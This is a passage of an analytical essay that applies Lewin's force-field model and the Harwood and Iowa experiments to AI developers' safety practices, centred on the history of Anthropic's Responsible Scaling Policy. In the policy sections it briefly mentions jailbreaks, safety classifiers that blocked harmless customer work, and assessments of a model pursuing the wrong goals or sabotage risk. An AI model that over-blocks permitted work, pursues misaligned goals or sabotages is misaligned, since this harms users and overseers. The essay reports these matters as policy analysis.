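# What pushes AI developers to adopt safety practices, and what holds them back

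## How the force-field model describes change in an organization

Frontier developers are companies that train AI models at or near the highest current capability, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. Some of the capabilities that make their models useful also make them dangerous. For example, a model that is good at finding faults in software can help a programmer repair a network or a criminal break into one. Many of these companies have published a safety framework, a policy on which model capabilities call for which safeguards. Their day-to-day practices are less settled than their published policies. Why does a developer that says it values a safety practice adopt it, delay it or drop it?

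The psychologist Kurt Lewin suggested looking at the pressures for and against a practice. In his model, what an organization does on an ordinary day is the level at which the pressures for more and the pressures for less cancel out. A shift in these pressures can explain why a company's practice changes while its leaders and stated beliefs stay the same. Leaders' sincerity is probably sometimes the whole explanation for what a company does, but it explains such a change poorly.

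### Three practices and what they cost

The practices that matter most here are tests for dangerous capabilities, release in stages, and security.

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model could help cause severe harm, for example with weapons or cyberattacks. Testers give the model tasks, work to get its best performance, and compare the result with a capability threshold, the level of dangerous ability at which the safety framework requires stronger safeguards. This takes specialists, and computing time that could have gone to training or to customers. The effect on the launch schedule is probably a bigger burden. The most informative tests use the finished model, so they happen between the end of training and the launch, when everybody at the company most wants to ship. A bad result then means extra safeguards, a later launch, or both.

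Staged deployment means giving a model to a few users first and widening access as evidence of its safety accumulates. The first users might be outside testers or a handful of business customers, with the general public getting access much later. The cost is mostly lost revenue, because a model that few people can use earns back little of what it cost to train. A rival may also release a comparable model and take the customers while the developer watches for problems.

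Security here mainly means protecting model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, because anyone who copies them has the model. Protecting them means limiting which employees can access them, watching for unusual traffic, and vetting staff and suppliers. These measures cost money and can slow research, because a researcher who has to ask permission before each experiment runs fewer experiments. Good security is also hard to defend in a budget meeting because its only result is that thefts don't happen.

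### Practice as a balance of forces

Lewin was a German Jew who left for the United States in 1933. According to Burnes (2019), in *The Origins of Lewin's Three Step Model of Change*, he was a child psychologist who was appalled by the racism and anti-Semitism of his new country and began applying a theory developed for studying children to the way adults treat each other. The theory's main statement on social change is *Frontiers in Group Dynamics*, an article published in 1947, the year Lewin died, and reprinted in the collection *Field Theory in Social Science*. Lewin was writing soon after Hiroshima, and he wanted social science to become useful quickly enough for society to survive the destructive powers that natural science had given it. Managers later adopted the model. According to Burnes (2004), in *Kurt Lewin and the Planned Approach to Change*, Lewin's work dominated the theory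 and practice of change management for more than forty years.

Lewin's first example is racial discrimination in two towns. In each town, some forces push toward more discrimination, such as the wish of some white residents to keep certain jobs for themselves. Other forces push toward less. Black residents may show signs of rebellion, for example, and some white residents may feel that things have gone too far. Discrimination stays at the level where the opposing forces are equally strong. Lewin called this a quasi-stationary equilibrium and compared it to a river, whose water changes all the time while the speed and direction of its flow stay the same.

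In symbols, if $f_{up}$ is the total force toward a higher level and $f_{down}$ the total force toward a lower one, counted as negative, then at the present level $L$

$$f_{up}(L) + f_{down}(L) = 0.$$

Just above $L$ the downward force is stronger, and just below $L$ the upward force is stronger, so practice drifts back to $L$ after a small disturbance. This pull grows with distance from $L$, and where it grows steeply, a given push moves practice only slightly. But the pull has a limited range, beyond which the net force may point away from $L$. The change then continues by itself, which Lewin thought typical of revolutions once they have overcome the initial resistance.

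The equation does not determine how strong the two forces are. Two developers may test their models equally thoroughly, one because nobody there cares much either way and the other because its safety staff and sales staff push equally hard in opposite directions. Lewin called the second condition one of high tension. For the same reason, a stable practice does not prove that anything is holding it in place, since it may be that nobody has tried to change it. One can speak of resistance only when conditions change and the practice does not, so the informative moments in a developer's history are disruptions such as a rival's launch or a frightening test result.

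In current usage, a driving force is a pressure that moves an organization toward a given change, and a restraining force is a pressure that holds it back. Lewin used "restraining force" more narrowly, for something that only obstructs, as a difficult task does. In his terms, a sales department's wish to launch early would be a driving force in the opposite direction. People who use the model today generally count both kinds of opposition as restraining forces, and for most purposes that does no harm.

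### Two ways to move the balance

If an organization's practice is a balance between drivers and restraints, one can raise it by adding drivers or by removing restraints. Both methods can get the organization to the same level, but Lewin claimed that its state at that level would depend on which method was used.

An example with invented numbers shows why. Let $x$ be how thoroughly a developer tests its models, on a scale from 0 to 10. Suppose the driving force has strength $15 - x$, because the case for more testing weakens as testing improves. Suppose also that the restraining force has strength $2x$, because each further step takes time and money. The two forces balance at $x = 5$, where each has a strength of 10, but management wants $x = 7$.

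- It can add 6 units of driving force, perhaps by penalizing teams that skip tests. The driving force becomes $21 - x$ and the balance moves to 7, where each side has a strength of 14.
- It can remove 6 units of restraint, perhaps by automating the slowest tests. The restraining force becomes $2x - 6$ and the balance again moves to 7, where each side has a strength of 8.

Testing is equally thorough either way, but the tension has risen from 10 to 14 on the first route and fallen from 10 to 8 on the second. Lewin associated high tension with fatigue, aggression, emotionality and less constructive behavior, and concluded that removing restraints is as a rule the better method. (Part of the support came from experiments in a sewing factory.)

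The organizational psychologist Edgar Schein writes in *Kurt Lewin's Change Theory in the Field and in the Classroom* (1995) that a new driving force often provokes an immediate counterforce, and practice then hardly changes. Removing restraints works better because the system usually contains driving forces already. But restraints are harder to get at, since many of them are personal defenses or norms that belong to the organization's culture. This partly explains why organizations keep adding driving forces anyway. An executive can announce a new testing rule in an afternoon, but finding out why engineers keep avoiding the old one takes much longer.

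### Unfreezing, moving and refreezing

Lewin observed that practice frequently reaches a new level and then slides back a few months later, so he made permanence part of the goal. A successful change has three parts: unfreezing the present level (if necessary), moving to the new one, and freezing practice there. Later writers usually call the last part refreezing. Burnes traces the scheme to Lewin's early work with children, who sometimes reach a new stage of development and then fall back from it.

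Unfreezing means loosening the forces that hold the old practice in place. The method depends on the case; Lewin thought that breaking through complacency sometimes required deliberately stirring up people's emotions. In Schein's more detailed account, unfreezing begins with disconfirmation, information that contradicts what people expected or hoped. They must then accept the information and connect it with something they care about, which produces survival anxiety, the sense that they will fail unless they change. Learning anxiety counteracts survival anxiety. It is the fear that by admitting a fault they will lose their effectiveness, their self-esteem or even their identity.

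Learning anxiety can grow as the bad news gets worse. Suppose an evaluation finds that a model is far more dangerous than its developers thought. To accept the result, they may have to accept that last year's tests were poor and that they relied on those tests to release last year's model, so it is easier to attack the new test. More bad news may only make them attack it harder, which is why Schein emphasizes psychological safety, conditions in which people can admit an error without losing face.

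Refreezing means building forces that will hold the new level. Habits, institutions and group standards can all do this. Members of a group often come to value a level of practice for its own sake, and they then ridicule or push out anyone who departs too far from it. This pressure restrains change until the group adopts a new standard, and then it protects the new practice. As an example of failure, Schein describes a course that teaches supervisors to give their staff more say. The lesson doesn't last long once they return to a company whose culture rewards only giving orders. Schein recommends training the whole group that holds the norm.

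Schein is also suspicious of copying other organizations' "best practices", because none of those organizations may have looked hard for a good solution, or the solution may work only in the culture it came from. This warning seems relevant to AI developers, who read each other's safety frameworks closely.

Lewin's three steps apply only to planned change, which *Successful Organizational Change* (Stouten et al., 2018) defines as deliberate activity that takes an organization from its present state to a future state it wants. Burnes stresses that Lewin wanted people to commit firmly only to the first step of a plan, check whether it had the effect they expected, and revise the rest. Much change is unplanned, and Lewin's balance of forces covers that too. If release dates move closer together and the testing period shrinks to fit, a developer has changed its practice although nobody decided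 that it should. In Lewin's terms, a restraint grew and the level of practice fell.

### Announced, routine and binding

A developer can adopt a safety practice at three levels. The practice is announced when the company has said publicly that it will follow it. It is routine when staff carry it out as part of their ordinary work. It is binding when the company follows it even if that means giving something up, for instance by holding back a profitable model because the tests are unfinished. Only a situation like this can show whether a practice is binding or just routine. If a developer has finished its tests on time before every launch, the practice is at least routine, but outsiders can't tell whether it is binding until a test runs late.

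An announced practice may never become routine. In *Institutionalized Organizations*, the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977) explained why this is common. Organizations adopt many of their departments, policies and programs because society regards them as proper. Adopting them brings legitimacy and resources, whether or not they work. But a program may interfere with the organization's work, and the organization can't openly reject it without losing support. The stable solution is decoupling, in which the organization adopts the practice on paper while daily work goes on as before.

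The signs of decoupling are vague goals, managers who leave the details to professionals whom nobody inspects closely, ceremonial evaluation, and performance figures that are hard to find. Meyer and Rowan's examples include hospitals that try to ignore information about cure rates. Outsiders often cooperate because taking credentials at face value is easier than inspecting. Decoupling doesn't require bad faith, and Meyer and Rowan think the people involved often believe in the arrangement and work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right.

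They expected decoupling mostly where output is difficult to judge, such as in research and development units. Safety work at an AI developer fits this description rather well, since a year without a catastrophe looks the same whether the precautions were good or the developer was merely lucky. In Lewin's terms, decoupling lets an organization satisfy a driving force without overcoming the restraining force. Outside pressure acts mainly on the published policy, which outsiders can see, while the burden of following it falls on the daily work.

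### A list of forces for one practice

Force-field analysis applies the model by listing, and sometimes scoring, the driving and restraining forces that keep a present practice where it is. For example, a developer that usually, but not always, finishes its dangerous-capability evaluations before releasing a model might consider finishing them every time, and delaying the release if necessary. An unscored list of the forces might look like the one below.

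Driving forces:

- Employees and leaders who believe the model could do serious harm
- A public promise to test before release
- Governments or large customers that ask to see results
- Fear of blame after an accident

Restraining forces:

- A launch date that customers and investors already expect
- Too few specialists, and too little computing time set aside for tests
- Results that people inside the company can argue about for weeks
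- The extra safeguards that a bad result would require
- A rival about to release a comparable model

A legal penalty for releasing untested models would add a driver. If Lewin is right, it would also raise the tension, leaving testers tired and product managers looking for a definition of "tested" that they can meet quickly. The developer can remove restraints by itself, by hiring more testers or agreeing beforehand on what counts as a bad result.

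A developer can't do much on its own about pressure from a rival. If it alone waits for its tests to finish, it may lose many customers, though no developer would lose customers by waiting if they all did. This is a collective action problem, in which each party gains by not acting even though all would be better off if all acted. Removing this restraint takes an agreement among competitors or a government rule that binds them all.

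## The experiments behind the model: wartime food habits and a pajama factory

Lewin's advice to remove restraints rather than add pressure owes much of its reputation to two studies. In the first, Lewin's staff tried to get housewives in Iowa to cook kidneys. In the second, two of Lewin's followers changed the jobs of workers in a pajama factory. Both studies found that people accept a change more readily when they have discussed it and helped decide it. It is harder to tell whether they did so because the restraints on them had weakened.

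### Kidneys, hearts and brains

In *Forces Behind Food Habits and Methods of Change* (1943), Lewin first asked who decides what a family eats. Food reaches the table through channels such as the shop, the garden and home canning, and at each point a "gatekeeper" lets it through or keeps it out. Interviews with 107 housewives showed that the wife controlled every channel except gardening, so she was the person to persuade. As a severe test, Lewin's staff chose kidneys, hearts and brains, which many women found disgusting or thought fit only for the poor.

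The subjects were six groups of 13 to 17 women who already met for Red Cross courses in home nursing. Two groups came from each of three income levels. At each level, one group heard a lecture and the other held a discussion that ended in a decision. Each session took about half an hour.

In the lectures, a nutritionist connected the meats with the war effort, explained their vitamins and minerals with charts, and described how to deal with the smell and texture. The women went home with recipes. In the other groups, the psychologist Alex Bavelas briefly introduced the same theme and asked the women how well an appeal to eat such meats would work on housewives like themselves. The women explained why they or their families wouldn't eat them. The nutritionist then answered these objections and handed out the same recipes. Finally, the women voted on whether to try one of the meats in the coming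 week.

Interviewers visited all the women at home seven days later. Of the 44 women in the decision groups, 23 (52%) had served at least one of the meats, compared with four of the 41 (10%) who had heard a lecture. Lewin's table also shows that 32% of the women in the decision groups and 3% of those in the lecture groups had served a meat that was new to them. Even among women who had never cooked any of the three meats, four of 14 tried one after a group decision, while none of 11 did after a lecture.

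The gap is large and appears at every income level, so chance is a poor explanation. But the two kinds of session differed in several ways. Bavelas was an experienced group leader, and the lecture groups had no equivalent. The decision groups also discussed how to check whether they had carried out their decision, and Lewin mentions nothing similar for the lectures. Some women may therefore have cooked a kidney because they expected someone to ask about it.

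The study is also hard to cite as evidence for removing restraints, because the lecturers removed restraints too, by giving out recipes and explaining how to get rid of the smell. But they didn't ask the women for a decision or let them raise their own objections. Answering a woman's own objection probably does remove a restraint, but a vote in front of her classmates looks more like a new driving force. Lewin thought the vote important. In *Field Theory in Social Science* he argued that a lecture can make people want to change without making them act, and that a decision connects the wish to the action. He argued that it also "freezes" the new conduct, because people tend to stick to what they have decided.

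One meal in one week is weak evidence of a habit, but other experiments ran longer. Group decision also worked better than a lecture at getting housewives to use more fresh milk, in checks after two and four weeks. In a maternity ward, a nutritionist spent about 25 minutes either with one mother or with a group of six. Four weeks later, every mother from the groups was giving her baby the recommended amount of cod liver oil. Lewin was careful about why such changes lasted. A housewife who has decided to use more milk may place a standing order with the milkman, and the milk then keeps coming whether or not she remembers the decision.

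Group decisions can also go wrong. In another experiment, Lewin compared student cooperatives that voted on how much whole wheat bread to eat with cooperatives that were asked to eat more. In the groups that were asked, students who preferred white bread were less eager to reach the goal. In three of the four groups that voted, eagerness hardly depended on taste. After a bitter argument, the fourth group voted by a small majority to eat only whole wheat, and more than half its members disliked the entire proposal. Its members were less eager to succeed than students whom outsiders had asked to do the same thing.

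### Changing jobs at Harwood

The Harwood Manufacturing Corporation made pajamas in Marion, Virginia. Its head, Alfred Marrow, a student of Lewin's, invited Lewin there in 1939 because output was low even though the factory paid more than others in the area. The history of what followed comes largely from *Democracy and worker representation in the management of change* (Desmond and Wilson, 2018), which compares the researchers' accounts with the labor union's.

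Bavelas ran the first experiments, in which groups of workers set their own production goals and output rose. In one team, the gain lasted for the nine months that he measured. Lewin drew on these factory experiments to claim that removing restraints leaves people less tense, but the direct evidence for that claim is thin. His "striking example" is one "nervous" worker who produced more, and more steadily, once she had cards to pace her work. John French, who replaced Bavelas in 1944, at first got very different results from the same methods. French attributed this to his difficulty in learning to lead democratically, and reported that the results improved as his leadership improved.

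*Field Theory in Social Science* describes experienced workers at Harwood who regained their speed so slowly after moving to a new sewing job that hiring beginners was cheaper. Under Lewin's theory, a harder task adds restraint and should have made the workers more tense, but they seemed less tense. Lewin concluded that they had lost their drive, because proud, fast workers were suddenly slow and the standard rate now looked out of reach. A fall in output can therefore come from more restraint or from less drive, and a manager can't tell which from the output figures alone.

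Lester Coch, Harwood's personnel manager, and French studied the problem in *Overcoming Resistance to Change* (1948), which became one of the most cited papers in management research. They compared four groups of workers whose jobs and piece rates (pay per unit) management had decided to change. The changes were small; the pressers, for example, now had to stack finished pajamas in a box instead of on a sheet of cardboard. The experiment probably took place in mid-1947, a few months after Lewin's death.

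The groups learned of the change in different ways:

- **No participation.** Managers called 18 hand pressers into a room, told them that competition made the new job and the new piece rate necessary, and answered questions.
- **Representatives.** Thirteen pajama folders received a fuller explanation and chose a few of their number to help design the job and set the rate.
- **Full participation.** In two groups, of eight and seven workers, everybody took part in designing the job and setting the rate.

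Coch and French used existing work groups rather than assigning workers at random. They had roughly matched the groups for earlier efficiency, size of the job change and group solidarity.

| Participation | Workers | Output after the change | Quit within 40 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18 | Fell to about two-thirds of the old rate and stayed there for about a month | 3 (17%) |
| Representatives | 13 | Reached 61 units an hour after 14 days (the standard rate was 60) | 0 |
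| Full | 8 and 7 | Dipped on the first day, recovered almost at once, then rose about 14% above the old rate | 0 |

The pressers were also openly hostile. They quarreled with the engineer who had designed the new method, deliberately held back production and filed grievances about the piece rate.

After 32 days, management scattered the pressers around the factory. About two and a half months later, Coch and French brought the 13 who remained back together for another new pressing job, this time with full participation, and they quickly reached the desired efficiency. This is the best evidence in the study because it compares workers with themselves, which shows that the first result didn't simply reflect who the pressers were. The comparison is still imperfect, because five of the original 18 were missing and the others had already been through one job change.

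### How far to trust the result

The famous 17% quit rate represents three people. If three of the 46 workers were going to quit whatever management did, there would be about one chance in 19 that all three would be pressers. That is suggestive, but too weak to support a theory of staff turnover. The differences in output are larger, but all the evidence on how workers behave without participation comes from one group.

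That group was also unusual because, according to Desmond and Wilson, the pressers had a custom of holding output at 50 units and had made a scapegoat of a colleague who exceeded it. Once the group was gone, the same worker reached 92. This supports Lewin's view that group standards hold individuals back. It also means the group with no say had a record of restricting output.

The groups that took part also got a much more vivid case for the change. Managers showed them two similar garments and told them that the one made in 1946 had sold for twice as much as the one made in 1947. *How to Deal With Resistance to Change*, an essay by Paul Lawrence, likewise describes a dramatic demonstration of the need to cut costs. In Lewin's terms, the demonstration added a driving force. In *The Coch and French Study: A Critique and Reinterpretation* (1981), Carleton Bartlem and Edwin Locke argued that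 the groups differed in much besides participation, including their training and how fair the new pay rates seemed to them, and that these differences could account for the results.

Special attention may also have contributed to the results. French knew of this danger. Jones (1992) quotes French's description of the "Hawthorne effect", in which workers at another factory produced more because researchers and managers took an interest in them. Jones's own analysis of the Hawthorne data found little sign of the effect, so I put less weight on this objection than on the differences in pay and explanation.

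Pay is also a reason to question the word "resistance". The International Ladies Garment Workers Union had won the right to negotiate Harwood's piece rates only at the end of 1946. William Gomberg, a union official, later wrote that the union hadn't known about the experiment, a claim Marrow thought improbable. Coch and French checked the disputed rate and judged it slightly generous. Desmond and Wilson reply that workers who hold back output may be protecting themselves from having to do more work for the same pay. They also doubt the story of the two garments, since consumer prices in general were rising quickly at the time. If they are right, what management called a restraint was partly a conflict of interest, and a friendlier meeting could hide that conflict without settling it. Coch and French were less inclined to blame the workers than their paper's title suggests. Burnes (2015),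 in *Understanding Resistance to Change*, stresses their view that resistance comes from the circumstances of a change and not from the individual.

*An Experiment on Participation in a Norwegian Factory* (1960), by French, Joachim Israel and Dagfinn Ås, describes an attempt to repeat the experiment in a shoe factory. With the union's full knowledge, some groups got a say in matters such as how to divide up the work, but they produced no more than groups without one. Attitudes toward management improved somewhat, mainly among workers who thought it legitimate for them to have this kind of say. One could defend the original result on the grounds that the Norwegian decisions had less to do with output than those at Harwood. But that defense supports a narrower claim than "participation raises output", something like "participation can help when it concerns the thing that is bothering people".

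Later research gives the broader idea some support. Doucouliagos combined 43 published studies in *Worker Participation and Productivity in Labor-Managed and Participatory Capitalist Firms* and found that firms in which workers take part in decisions tend to be more productive. Laws that require companies to share control with workers were associated with lower productivity. Both findings are correlations, and the first may arise because well-run firms are more willing to consult their staff.

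### What carries over to AI developers

The experiments give a developer a decent reason to involve engineers before it decides how a new safety test will work. The engineers know which steps waste time, and like the women in Iowa, they may have objections that a specialist can answer quickly once someone raises them. Some objections will be correct. An engineer may have noticed that the test measures the wrong thing, and a manager who dismisses this as resistance will end up with a worse test.

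Harwood's management had already decided to cut costs, and workers could choose only how to do it. The nearest equivalent is a developer whose leaders decide that testing must finish before release, then ask staff how to do it. Neither study shows that leaders will keep to such a decision when it delays a valuable product. Lewin's idea of the gatekeeper is more useful here because it directs attention to whoever can hold back a launch. Winning over the testers achieves little if that person took no part in the discussions.

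Safety is also harder to measure than Harwood's output, which could be counted in pajamas. A team that helps design its own safety test might choose one that is quick and popular but shallow, and the number of completed tests would still look good. The bread experiment also suggests a risk in forcing a vote, since a rule that passes narrowly after a fight may get less cooperation than a plain request.

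These experiments have limited bearing on competition between companies. The food study involved no rivalry, since a housewife who cooked kidneys lost nothing if her neighbor served steak. At Harwood, management gave competition as the reason for the change, and discussion among the workers could not remove that competition. Likewise, agreement among an AI developer's staff would not change a rival's launch date.

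## Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, issued its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023 to influence both its own staff and its rivals. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organization GovAI, describes the policy as the first safety framework of its kind from any company. Anthropic has since revised it eight times. Holden Karnofsky, who led the largest revision, has described how the policy affected daily work at the company, which outsiders rarely see.

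### The if-then design

The policy consisted of if-then commitments. If a model reached a capability threshold, Anthropic had to have a stricter set of safeguards ready. For instance, a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would need stronger protection against misuse and theft. Anthropic called these sets of safeguards AI Safety Levels, or ASLs. When it announced version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) said it had defined ASL-2 and ASL-3 in detail but left ASL-4 and above mostly undefined, hoping to fill them in once it knew more about the models that would need them.

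Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) still described the policy in its opening lines as "a public commitment not to train or deploy" models capable of catastrophic harm without adequate protection. Under that commitment, Anthropic would have to stop if the safeguards weren't ready.

Anthropic wanted the policy to work as a forcing function inside the company. If a launch could not go ahead without safeguards, everyone who wanted the launch would have a reason to help build them. Anthropic also hoped that competitors would publish similar policies, and that these would become industry standards or shape laws. It expected the thresholds to help bring this about, because a company that crossed one could show governments the evidence and ask for rules that bind the whole industry.

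Karnofsky, who helped devise this kind of policy in 2023, says that a voluntary pause was never a main goal. He expected companies to work hard on safeguards mainly because missing a standard they had set publicly would embarrass them. In Lewin's terms, a forcing function like this adds a driving force without reducing the restraints, so it should create tension wherever the restraints are strong.

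### How the policy got the filters built

The policy's clearest success concerns chemical and biological weapons. To meet the ASL-3 standard, Anthropic had to make its models hard to jailbreak, meaning hard to trick into giving help that they would normally refuse. Its researchers built classifiers, separate models that read users' requests and Claude's answers and block dangerous material. Karnofsky describes what it took to turn this research into a working safeguard:

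1. Researchers gave the classifiers priority, largely because the policy had created pressure to resist jailbreaks.
2. Engineers fitted the classifiers into the systems that serve customers, and worked to keep them cheap and smooth to run.
3. The classifiers kept improving, so the engineers had to keep adapting those systems.
4. Customers complained when a classifier blocked harmless work. Some asked for exemptions, and somebody had to rule on each request.
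5. Other companies that offer Claude on their own platforms had to run the same classifiers under the same rules.

These people worked in different departments, with other priorities and their own views about what was dangerous. Karnofsky thinks that without the policy, only some would have made the filters a priority, and protection would have been weak. Because of the policy, everyone knew that leadership had publicly committed to the goal. The policy also gave one official, the Responsible Scaling Officer, the job of tracking decisions across the company that might affect that goal. The officer met regularly with the departments, and Karnofsky advised teams on what the standard required.

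Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards in May 2025, when it could no longer make a good case that the risk was low without them. It also published a report explaining why it thought the safeguards were good enough. According to Karnofsky, that report now helps to keep them in place. When someone proposes an exemption or a change to the filters, a colleague often points out that the company would have to explain it in the next update. This scrutiny seems to work without anybody threatening to stop a launch.

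It is harder to say how much credit the policy deserves. The evidence comes mostly from one insider, Karnofsky, who was judging work he had helped to manage. Other developers have since built similar filters, so Anthropic might have built them without the policy. But Karnofsky also admits he is unsure whether the filters were worth the effort, which an advocate would probably have left out. His account of many departments working toward different goals is also plausible, since most large companies work that way.

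In February 2026 Anthropic gave itself until January 2027 to become at least as good at finding jailbreaks in its weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find them. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), it met this goal in October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September.

### Requirements nobody wanted to trigger

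The next safety levels had no such effect. Karnofsky found that they did not make preparations urgent, even though Anthropic's leaders thought their models might well cross the higher thresholds within two years. The goals were daunting and abstract, and staff could either try approaches that were unlikely to work or improve security gradually and hope that the requirements wouldn't apply soon. RAND, a research organization, considers its most demanding standard for protecting model weights "currently not possible" to meet. Karnofsky compares the situation to a five-kilometer race, in which a runner will go faster by aiming for a personal record than for the world record.

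Requirements that people can't meet also affect how they judge whether those requirements apply. If Anthropic had declared one of the higher thresholds crossed, its policy would have required it to slow down or stop, even if no other developer did. Karnofsky describes feeling enormous pressure to conclude that the models lacked the relevant abilities, or that the safeguards would be ready in time. He doesn't think the company made any unreasonable decisions.

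A small calculation shows why this can happen even among honest people. Suppose staff think there is a probability $p$ that a model has crossed a threshold. Missing a real crossing does harm $m$, and declaring one costs the company $c$, whether or not the crossing is real. Declaring then looks worthwhile when

$$p > \frac{c}{m}.$$

Let $m$ be 100. If a declaration means running filters, with a burden of 10, staff should declare as soon as $p$ exceeds 10%. If it means a long pause, with a burden of 80, they should wait until $p$ exceeds 80%. Someone who puts $p$ at 50% would declare in the first case but not in the second. Yet the burden of a pause has no bearing on whether the model has crossed the threshold. Test results were often too ambiguous to settle that question, so the burden could easily influence the answer.

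In February 2026, one of Anthropic's thresholds was the ability to do all the work of an entry-level researcher at the company. If a model crossed it, Anthropic had to write an "affirmative case", an argument showing how it had reduced the risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals. On February 10, Anthropic (2026) announced on its page of policy updates that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold, but added that a crossing was getting harder to rule out and that the assessment was more subjective than it would like. Two weeks later it abolished the threshold. The finding may well have been right, and Anthropic published a report on the model's sabotage risk anyway, as it had promised. But the finding was also convenient for Anthropic, and outsiders had no good way to check it.

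### What version 3.0 changed

Version 3.0 took effect on February 24, 2026. Anthropic now separates its own plans, which it intends to carry out whatever its rivals do, from its recommendations for the whole industry.

Anthropic dropped its promise to pause, the higher ASLs, the requirement for an affirmative case, and its own commitment to protect model weights from the strongest state-backed thieves. It now only recommends that level of protection to the industry. Anthropic kept all the safeguards it was already running, including the filters. It also kept the Responsible Scaling Officer, an anonymous channel for reporting violations, and a yearly outside check on whether it follows its procedures.

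The main additions are two kinds of document. A Frontier Safety Roadmap sets out specific safety goals that are not hard commitments. Anthropic calls them "ambitious, yet achievable" and publicly grades its progress toward them. A Risk Report, due every three to six months, assesses the overall danger from the company's models, including certain models it uses only internally. If Anthropic justifies going ahead mainly by arguing that other developers create similar risks anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must approve the report.

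Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) attributes the rewrite to a collective action problem. If a careful developer paused alone, it would lose its ability to do safety research, and the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Anthropic concedes that this hasn't happened yet.

The four revisions since then have been smaller, with no consistent move toward a stricter or looser policy. In April the company stated explicitly that it may still pause whenever it sees fit, and later that month it gave the Trust power to request outside reviews of Risk Reports. In May it redefined its threshold for new chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.4, which took effect in July and was still current in November, requires Anthropic to disclose that it has redacted something from a public report. But it also lets the company restrict the completely unredacted report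 to as few as 200 employees. Previously, all staff with regular clearance could read it.

### Imitation, and the clauses on rivals

OpenAI and Google DeepMind published similar frameworks within months of Anthropic's, and by early 2026 Williams and Freund counted 11 other companies that had one. California, New York and the European Union have started to require such frameworks.

Anthropic's chief executive believes that competition for staff drives much of this imitation. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's responsible practices had attracted them. He writes that those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He gives no figures, though, and governments were also pressing companies to adopt safety practices. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies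 promised to publish frameworks, so some of the 11 may have been responding to governments more than to Anthropic.

A company can copy a document without copying the work behind it, as Meyer and Rowan would have predicted. Karnofsky used to expect companies to compete over the text of their policies. He now thinks employees who believe in a policy do good work in its spirit, and that other companies then match the parts of that work they can see. On this view, a published Risk Report is more useful than a strict clause because readers can compare it with a rival's report. He accepts that a company with no interest in safety could adopt the text of version 3.0 and do very little.

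Imitation can also weaken safety. Williams and Freund worry that companies that modeled their frameworks on Anthropic's will drop commitments as Anthropic did, but not adopt the new reports it added.

Several of these policies state what happens if a rival behaves badly. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its counterpart to the Responsible Scaling Policy, has such a clause. Anthropic has changed its own clause twice.

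| Policy | What rivals must do for the clause to apply | What the developer then may or must do |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Develop AI so recklessly that global catastrophe is imminent | May loosen its own restrictions |
| Anthropic, 2024 | Pass a threshold, or be about to, without equivalent safeguards | May lower its safeguards, while pressing the US government to act |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Develop or release a high-risk model without comparable safeguards | May lower its safeguards if it announces this, judges that it adds little risk, and stays more protective than the rival |
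| Anthropic, 2026 | Have strong safeguards of their own, or be clearly behind | Must match the rivals' protection, or make a strong case that its models are safe, and delay until it can |

OpenAI's clause is stricter than Anthropic's 2024 version in one useful respect. It requires OpenAI to stay more protective than its worst rival, so OpenAI can't lower its safeguards all the way to that rival's level. Anthropic's 2024 clause set no such limit.

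Anthropic previously promised strong safeguards and reserved the right to lower them. Under the 2026 clause, it promises weaker safeguards and will raise them if others do. Two developers that each promise to keep strong safeguards until the other abandons them can both keep them indefinitely. But if each waits for strong evidence that the other has improved before raising its own, both can keep weak safeguards indefinitely without breaking their promises.

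Karnofsky doesn't expect much from these clauses, partly because a company can rarely find out what protections its rivals use internally. He also rejects the idea that the race is a coordination problem, although the policy he led describes it as a collective action problem. He thinks some companies close to the frontier would welcome a rival's pause as an opportunity. If he is right, no conditional promise from Anthropic will persuade them.

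### Did Anthropic break a promise?

Many people had understood the old policy as a promise that Anthropic would stop building its tools if it believed they had outgrown its ability to control them. Sarah Myers West, co-executive director of the AI Now Institute, is quoted explaining it that way in the institute's *Anthropic loosens safety pledge to compete with its AI peers*.

*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces a list of nine criticisms of the company by Nathan Calvin, who campaigns for AI safety. One of them is that Anthropic abandoned the commitment. Calvin also objected that Anthropic had written a separate and weaker "frontier compliance framework", with no binding rules on models used inside the company. Amodei replied that both changes were necessary for flexibility. He also listed costly steps Anthropic had taken for safety, including its filters against biological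 weapons.

Karnofsky concedes part of the charge, writing that Anthropic gave the impression that it had bound itself and is responsible for that. But he argues that the company could always revise the policy, which had always allowed for rivals who ignored similar limits. This argument fits the 2024 version better than the original, whose exception for an "extreme emergency" was much narrower than one for ordinary competition. Commenters on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* argued about similar wording in an earlier text on if-then commitments, which mentioned delaying development "if needed". One thought it would be odd to read "if needed" as "unless other groups are not also delaying".

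Karnofsky thinks that if Anthropic had kept the promise and used the exception only when it had to, other developers would have learned that a commitment lapses as soon as it becomes inconvenient. Critics can answer that rewriting the policy in advance teaches the same lesson earlier. Still, Anthropic explained its reasons publicly before it reached the levels at which the old promise would have forced it to stop.

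Karnofsky also doubts that a pause by one company would have done much good. He expects that, with the evidence of danger still ambiguous, the public would have seen the company as alarmist and rivals would have found it easier to raise money and hire.

Williams and Freund at first disliked the new version, mainly because it dropped the commitment to pause, but warmed to it on a closer reading. They had never thought Anthropic was likely to pause, and they prefer an honest policy to a promise the company wouldn't keep. They also value the Risk Reports. But they point out that a pause would have been a credible alarm, and that a report in which the company admits to unacceptable risk while carrying on will not get the same attention.

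The most telling criticism is that Anthropic could have promised more with little sacrifice, such as a minimum level of staffing for its safety goals or board approval before it releases models above a certain capability. Neither promise would have made Anthropic fall behind its competitors. Competition therefore explains why the company dropped its commitment to pause, but not why it replaced that commitment with so few binding ones.

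### How firmly each part took hold

Anthropic announced a commitment to pause but withdrew it before the company had any model that would have required it to either pause or break the commitment.

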